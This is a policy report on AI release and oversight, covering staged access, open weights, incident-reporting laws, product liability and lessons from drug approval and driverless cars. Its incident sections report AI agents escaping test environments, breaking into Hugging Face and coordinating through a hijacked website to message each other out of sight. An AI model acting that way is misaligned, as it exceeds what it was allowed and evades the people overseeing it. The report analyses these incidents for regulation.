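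Small developers need to know where the threshold is, even if few companies can build a model that comes near it, as the administration could argue. Otherwise they cannot tell whether their next model will qualify. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model also needs to know when it is likely to get the new version and what would make it a trusted partner.

### How much has to be secret?

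There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy about the rules for access is much harder to justify.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, because nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments in secure facilities. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take extra time, though the centres already have suitable staff and contracts. Publishing the criteria should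 pose little security risk, since knowing that a partner must, say, operate a power grid would not help an attacker break into one.

Anthropic's ledger is another way to combine secrecy with some accountability. When Anthropic confirms a flaw that it cannot yet describe in public, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can realistically work out the description from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company has not altered the text.

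A hash cannot show that a flaw is serious, or even real. It proves only that the description existed by the day the hash became public, since the other dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. Still, the NSA could use the same method for its threshold. Before testing a model, it could publish a hash of the document that sets the threshold, then release the document once secrecy was no longer necessary. People could then check that officials had not changed the threshold to suit a particular company.

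### Models that nobody can recall

Staged access, as Anthropic and OpenAI practised it in 2026, relies on the developer's control of its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control, and users can then remove the safeguards by further training. Publication must therefore be the last stage, and it should require stronger evidence than a stage the developer can reverse.

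Defenders of open-weight models can answer that recall is dangerous too. Fable 5's users lost it within days because of a directive they had no part in, and a government could not have taken downloaded copies from them so easily. Published weights also let small companies and independent researchers study a model without asking to become a trusted partner. These real advantages may well outweigh the loss of control for a model with modest abilities. They are less persuasive for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because the victims of an attack gain little from the attacker's freedom to use it without permission.

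A developer can still stage access before it publishes a model's weights by hosting the model on its own servers, first for vetted users and then for the public. The results will be misleading if the hosted version has filters that a downloader could remove. Some testing therefore has to use the model without its filters and with the extra training that a determined attacker might give it.

Restricting access to a model helps only until another developer has one as capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which have open weights. If that estimate holds, Glasswing gave defenders until about April 2027 at the latest before someone else had a model as capable as Mythos Preview. At the rate of repair since May, more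 than three-quarters of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would still be unfixed then.

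## What have duties after release shown in practice?

Once a model is in general use, the public depends largely on post-market duties, which require a company to monitor its product, report what goes wrong, and correct or withdraw it. These duties are very new for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving such systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

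*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains the reasoning behind incident-reporting laws. AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and they may not want to disclose their worst incidents. A duty to report should narrow that gap, and evidence from real incidents can settle arguments that can't be settled by theory.

### Who must report what

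| Rule | Who must report | Events that count | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
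| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same events | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state within the Act's limits |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
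| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (from January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028) | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | Civil penalty |

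Article 55 doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows, but the EU's Code of Practice does. Providers can use the Code, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The provider should also look for the root cause and mention any related near misses.

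The duties for high-risk systems go further. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, partly from the organisations that use it. After reporting an incident under Article 73, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These duties have no practical record yet because the EU postponed them.

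California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as any of four events. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

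The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under Article 55 is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. That would hardly affect such a company's finances, though a finding that it broke a safety law could still damage its reputation.

### A harmful update under EU and Californian law

Suppose a company has signed the Code, and its chatbot runs on a model that the EU and California both regulate. In March 2027 the company releases an update that makes the chatbot more likely to agree with a suicidal person's despair and less likely to direct them to help.

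| Date in 2027 | What happens | Must the company report it in the EU? | In California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company releases the update | No | No |
| 6 March | A user dies by suicide after several conversations | Not yet, because the company doesn't know | No |
| 15 March | Monitoring shows that poor replies to people in distress have tripled, and the company restores the old version | Probably not | No |
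| 10 April | The family finds the conversations and sends them to the company | Yes, by 20 April | No |

On 15 March the company knows that its chatbot has been giving worse answers, but it does not know of anyone they have hurt. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The worse answers are a warning that such harm is likely, but the company can reasonably say it knows of no serious incident.

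The family's letter changes that. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats an indirect causal link as enough, and Seghir and van den Broek take this to include an output that nudges a person towards a harmful choice. The guidance concerns high-risk systems, but a regulator would probably interpret the same definition similarly under Article 55. The Code therefore gives the company ten days from 10 April. Even if the company meets every deadline, the AI Office may not hear of the death until 45 days after it happened.

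If the user had survived with serious harm to their mental health, the company would have had until 25 April to report it. Article 73 would add no further duty, even after December 2027, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. It would apply if a hospital used a product built on the same model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, which is a high-risk use. The product's provider would then have to report a death to the national authority too.

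The company would have nothing to report under California's SB 53, even if the user had lived in Los Angeles. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. Even 60 such deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe, because the law ties that term to a single incident involving certain conduct, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois.

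A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But an update that made a chatbot miss people in crisis would lower that number, and an official who saw only the total might think fewer users had needed help.

### What companies have reported

Nobody outside the authorities knows how many reports companies have filed. Neither the Commission nor California has published a count, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. The public's information comes from press reports, mostly about OpenAI.

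OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably covers the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale in Europe, which supports the argument that the break-in was reportable. A break-in by an unreleased model alone would be harder to bring under the rules, although such a model may well be more dangerous than a released one.

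OpenAI's reporting of two other incidents is less clear. Security researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is vague about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

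The other incident concerns a German-language website that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used for sending each other messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had filed a report. He would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came without undue delay. Publishing the date of each report, even without its contents, would let them check this and reveal little confidential information.

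### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before 2 August the AI Office could only talk to providers about how they assessed and reduced risks. Since then it has been able to demand documents and seek fines. That month it began to send formal requests for information. These cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to a statement by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen quoted in Bot Mutiny.

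The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter more than the requests, because they let the AI Office hear about an incident from someone other than the developer. The Commission has not published figures on their use.

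No fine under Article 55 has become public, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission's most visible step so far has been asking for better information. In September a spokesman told developers that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and should describe precisely what a company planned to do.

### California's first year

SB 53 faced its first large test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*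 reports that none of them triggered the law.

Arnold and Llerena explain why it was so difficult to decide whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported. Nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents got around restrictions, but the first public accounts did not make clear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape, which favours reporting. However, a break-in with limited damage does not easily show a materially higher risk of mass death. Officials would have needed a detailed investigation to decide whether the company had to file a report, although they are supposed to use such reports to decide what to investigate.

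Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, the report could have been very short. Under the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the form covers the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't cover how the developer discovered the problem, how long the developer took to stop it, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

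Other parts of SB 53 may be producing more information. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in February and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes this. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These could give officials some warning about models that the public has never seen, but the summaries are confidential.

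Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, between acting too early and waiting too long. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues find that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

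The Carnegie report explains the purpose of SB 53 persuasively, but the past year offers little evidence that the law's incident reports serve that purpose. The best-known break-in became public without such a report, and officials said the law did not require one. Some of the Carnegie report's writers also have a stake in the outcome. One has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

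### Who pays for a fault that nobody found?

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive will increasingly provide for compensation, which reporting duties do not. Someone who suffers harm must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect inside an AI model is hard, and the directive makes it somewhat easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

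The directive's treatment of updates matters especially for AI. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. The company in the invented case therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its chatbot was safe at launch. It also could not avoid liability by leaving a dangerous fault unfixed.

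The company might then argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Its own ignorance would not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that this defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. By 2027 developers will have known for months that they can replay old conversations with a new model and grade the answers. If that method would have revealed the harmful replies, the defence should fail and the company should pay compensation.

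The directive makes developers pay for harm from defects they could have looked for. If no available method could have revealed the defect, the injured person bears the loss, at least until researchers find a way to detect it in a product that the developer still controls. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it, so people in some countries may have better protection than people in others.

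This division is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, which the developer can keep testing and changing. It is harder to apply to a model with published weights. The developer can offer an update but cannot install it on other people's computers, and lawyers may argue about whether the model is still under the developer's control. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

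The directive still excludes many harms, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A jobseeker who loses a benefit payment because the employment service's chatbot gave a wrong deadline has suffered only a financial loss and would need to rely on another law. Someone who suffers discrimination would also need another law. The usual time limit for claims is ten years after the product went on the market, but it can extend to twenty-five years for injuries that are slow to emerge.

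### Harm below the threshold

The harmful update shows a general problem with reporting thresholds, which depend on single events and can miss slow harm made up of many small changes. When replies that encouraged emotional reliance became more common with GPT-5.4, probably none of the rules in the table would have required OpenAI to report the increase, even if all of them had been in force. A person's serious illness might be reportable under the AI Act, but the wider pattern would not be.

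Two arguments for a high reporting threshold are that an agency receiving thousands of minor reports may overlook the important one, and that companies have to spend time writing them. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

Arnold and Llerena answer that a threshold should depend on how much work the report requires. The existing state laws require so little that they could cover many more events and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, such as an unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, which would also free staff to deal with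 problems as they happen.

Periodic reports would suit gradual harm too. A law could require large developers to report every three months how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, which OpenAI already measures, and to explain any rate that had doubled. The numbers would depend on each company's definitions, so they would be poor for comparing companies but useful for noticing when one company's product had got worse.

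### Who notices?

Every deadline in the table depends on when someone, usually the developer, learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for harm may never have to report any.

Outsiders first made all three OpenAI incidents public. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case, and Reuters connected OpenAI to the German website. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. Anthropic did find its own break-ins, but started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

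Outside investigators can help if they have enough access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, examine the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 had joined the attack, details that no Californian incident form would have required. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A regulator with its own powers would not have to accept such terms.

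Members of the public can also report incidents in California, through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the law requires the form to ask why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A bereaved parent with a transcript would find that hard to answer, and the incident usually wouldn't qualify under the present definition.

Liability gives developers another reason to look for faults. A company that finds a fault early can correct it before more people have a claim. But it may prefer not to know, because internal records of a fault are useful evidence for claimants. The EU directive reduces that temptation because its test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company gains little by not looking. The Commission has tried to remove a similar fear about reporting. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's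 template for incidents involving the most capable models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers about the regulator, but claimants' lawyers will still want to see the report.

These incentives work only when people can connect a harm to its cause. The family in the invented case has a transcript as evidence, but someone who slowly lost contact with friends while relying on a chatbot may never think of making a claim, and would have trouble proving one.

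### What happens to a report?

Reports protect people only if someone acts on them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and may pass them to other authorities, but SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The annual summary will combine and anonymise them, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) explains. Article 55 of the AI Act also sets no deadline for authorities to respond, whereas Article 73 gives national authorities seven days.

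Supporters reply that even a report that changes nothing at first can provide evidence for later rules. Events in California partly support this. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside platforms. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI, which had opposed the stricter SB 1047, also asked for a stronger SB 53.

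Incidents can clearly lead to better rules. But the incidents that did so in California came to light through voluntary disclosures, journalists and outside researchers, so they are weak evidence that SB 53's own reports are useful. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but the yearly outside audits in SB 1047 would at least have given the state another source of information.

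Secrecy also limits what other developers can learn, because they cannot test for a newly reported fault if the report is confidential and the annual summary is too general. Confidentiality could also weaken liability in the EU, because a defect may still count in law as undiscoverable while only one company and one agency know how to find it. An authority could avoid much of this by publishing a description of each new kind of fault and a test for it, without naming the company or revealing anything that would help an attacker.

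## What do medicines and driverless cars show about limited release and later monitoring?

The rules for AI are too new to show whether limited release followed by monitoring protects people over many years. Medicines and driverless cars have longer records. In both fields, companies release a product in stages, and a public authority can hold a company at one stage or send it back to an earlier one.

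### Drug trials and what they miss

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before it is sold. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, usually assigning patients at random so that the groups are otherwise similar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before approving a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. After approval, companies and doctors report side effects, and the FDA can add warnings, require more studies or withdraw the drug.

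MDedge reports that the main trials behind a drug's approval mostly enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even if a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of a particular harm, the drug could still cause almost 3,000 cases among a million patients. Tests of a chatbot have the same limitation. A harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in a six-month trial.

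A 2017 study in JAMA by Downing, Shah and colleagues (abstract reproduced by katheride in *Hot Topics*) measured how often the FDA had to respond to such discoveries among the 222 new drugs it approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one "safety event", meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the FDA usually responded by warning doctors and patients while the drug stayed on sale.

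Withdrawing a drug can take much longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that at least one country took off the market. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal. These drugs are the worst failures and aren't typical, but they suggest that medicine has been slow to correct harms as well as to detect them. OpenAI, by contrast, could replace its flattering chatbot within days of noticing the fault.

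### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway resembles learning from deployment more closely. The agency created it in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for full trials. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A shrinking tumour, for example, may be a sign that patients will live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real.

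*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes what patients have gained from the pathway. Merck credits it with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. One estimate is that cancer drugs approved through the pathway had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

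Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)*, reviewed accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2025. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60% of cases and were still running trials in 26%. The other 14% had ended in withdrawal, most often because the drug did not work. Giving patients earlier access means that some drugs will fail, so the withdrawals alone do not discredit the pathway. It matters more how long patients keep taking a drug that does not help them. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn American approvals for cancer drugs that were based on trials without a comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average, and one lasted ten.

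Companies have often been late with the trials they promised. In 2022 a federal inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion date. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. Delay is also a warning sign about the drug itself, because the cancer drugs with the greatest benefit tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*.

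In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug priced at $56,000 a year, on evidence so uncertain that three of the agency's advisers resigned. After the scandal, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in late 2022. The act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it grants accelerated approval. It also makes companies report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

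FDA data on cancer drugs support requiring confirmatory trials to start early. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that full approval took three years on average when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it began later. Part of the difference may be because companies with promising drugs prepare their trials sooner.

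It is too early to say how well the reform has worked. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was almost five years late. The inspector general counted differently, so the two figures do not show a trend. Many of the overdue trials also probably belong to approvals that predate the reform.

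Drugs that reach patients on less evidence have more safety problems discovered later. In the JAMA study, drugs with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, although the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was wide (1.15 to 4.21). *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes ordinary new warnings, which the JAMA study left out, so the 69% is not comparable with the earlier 32%.

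The most useful result for other fields is that later safety actions were more common among drugs whose required follow-up included safety analyses. Of these drugs, 12 of 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of 39 whose required follow-up did not include such analyses. Closer study may have revealed more harm, or the FDA may have asked for closer study of drugs it was already worried about.

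### Cruise and the missing footage

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission shares authority over the cars. San Francisco asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the fleets expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

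On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, so a test of that manoeuvre alone would probably not have exposed the danger.

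According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the following day and showed them video that ended at the first stop, but did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

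The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but still let the company test with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Because the permits were separate, the DMV could return Cruise to testing with a person who could take over the car, instead of having to choose between allowing full service and banning it entirely.

### Waymo and human drivers

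Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, has the best evidence of safety for driverless cars. Its own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is the latest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injury, serious injury or airbag deployment than human drivers, and no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

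In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They read company reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo's rate against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
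|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with injury | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | All police-reportable | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | With non-fatal injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
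| Teoh and colleagues | Involving a cyclist | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The last row rests on three crashes, so it provides almost no evidence about cyclists either way. The data on deaths are just as limited. Waymo had no fatal crash in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

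The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is below both human estimates and about half the lower one.

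Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. They cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all kinds.

### What carries over to AI

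The Waymo results are convincing because researchers could count crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. Researchers learn much less from a release stage that lacks either a measured outcome or a comparison group. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had a good comparison group but measured whether users liked the answers. In medical terms, user approval was an unvalidated surrogate for benefit to users. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a surrogate must both correlate with the real outcome and predict how that outcome changes after treatment. Nobody had shown that a rise in user approval means that people are better off. Drug regulators also sometimes accept weaker evidence. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group are becoming more common.

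The record of accelerated approval is a reason to distrust promises of later study. An AI developer that releases a companion chatbot and promises to study emotional dependence afterwards has the same incentives as a drug company with an unfinished trial. A regulator could require the developer to enroll the study's participants before wide release. It could also let permission expire on a fixed date unless the results arrive, which would give the developer a reason to finish on time. The FDA's power to withdraw a drug puts less pressure on companies, because the drug stays on sale until the agency acts.

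Regulators also need data that a company has not selected. The DMV spent ten days without the most important part of the Cruise video, and learned of it only from another agency. Even the independent study of Waymo relied on mileage that the company chose to publish. Other operators publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Companies also write the crash descriptions, and they had redacted parts of nearly all those that Teoh and colleagues read. When Jang used an AI model to read such descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where contact-point data showed that it was. AI incident reports that contain only a developer's short summary are likely to have the same weakness.

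### Where the comparison fails

| | New drug | Driverless taxi | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | A condition in a defined group of patients | Carrying passengers within set areas | None that covers everything people do with it |
| Measure of exposure | Dose and length of treatment | Miles driven | Messages or hours, which differ enormously in risk |
| Outcome to count | Survival, symptoms and side effects | Crashes and injuries | Different for each use, and often unrecorded |
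| Natural comparison | A placebo or existing treatment | Human drivers in the same places | A search engine, a friend, a professional or nothing |

The boundaries are less clear in medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. But a doctor at least considers each patient, and nobody makes a similar judgment when someone starts asking a homework chatbot about suicide.

The lack of a measure of exposure is a serious problem. OpenAI can report bad replies per 100,000, but that rate counts a reply about a recipe the same as a reply to someone in crisis. It could fall because more people ask for recipes, even as replies to people in crisis get worse. Developers can partly solve this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of conversation, but only if they already know which kinds matter.

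Another difference is that a drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout a three-year confirmatory trial, whereas a developer may replace a chatbot's model several times in that period. Waymo also updates its software, so its figures average over many versions, but the driving task and the definition of a crash stay much the same.

Crash rates and drug trials are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Unlike drug side effects, misuse can spread as chatbot users share ways around safeguards, so a low rate in the first month does little to predict the rate in the sixth.

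A developer that hosts its AI model can run A/B tests at little cost, which gives it an advantage over drug companies. But these tests would not work for measuring effects on a whole society, because people who never use the model still compete for jobs with those who do.

The analogy is much stronger when the product has a narrow purpose. The employment service's chatbot has a stated use, so its managers can count how often it gives a wrong deadline and compare its error rate with human advisers' on the same questions. They could test it much as researchers test a drug, but the results would apply only to questions about jobs and benefits, not to everything else the underlying model can do.

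## When is it better to wait, to release in part or to release in full?

Anyone who decides whether to release an AI system can mistakenly block a safe one, so that people lose its benefits, or mistakenly allow a harmful one. Stricter rules reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful refusals, so the best rule depends on how likely and how serious each mistake is.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper from Lancaster University, turns this idea into rules for stopping, waiting and going ahead. They depend on the ratio of two expected costs:

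(chance that the system is safe × cost of blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of allowing it)

The regulator should stop the system at once if the ratio is very low and let it go ahead if the ratio is very high. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, because new evidence could change the decision.

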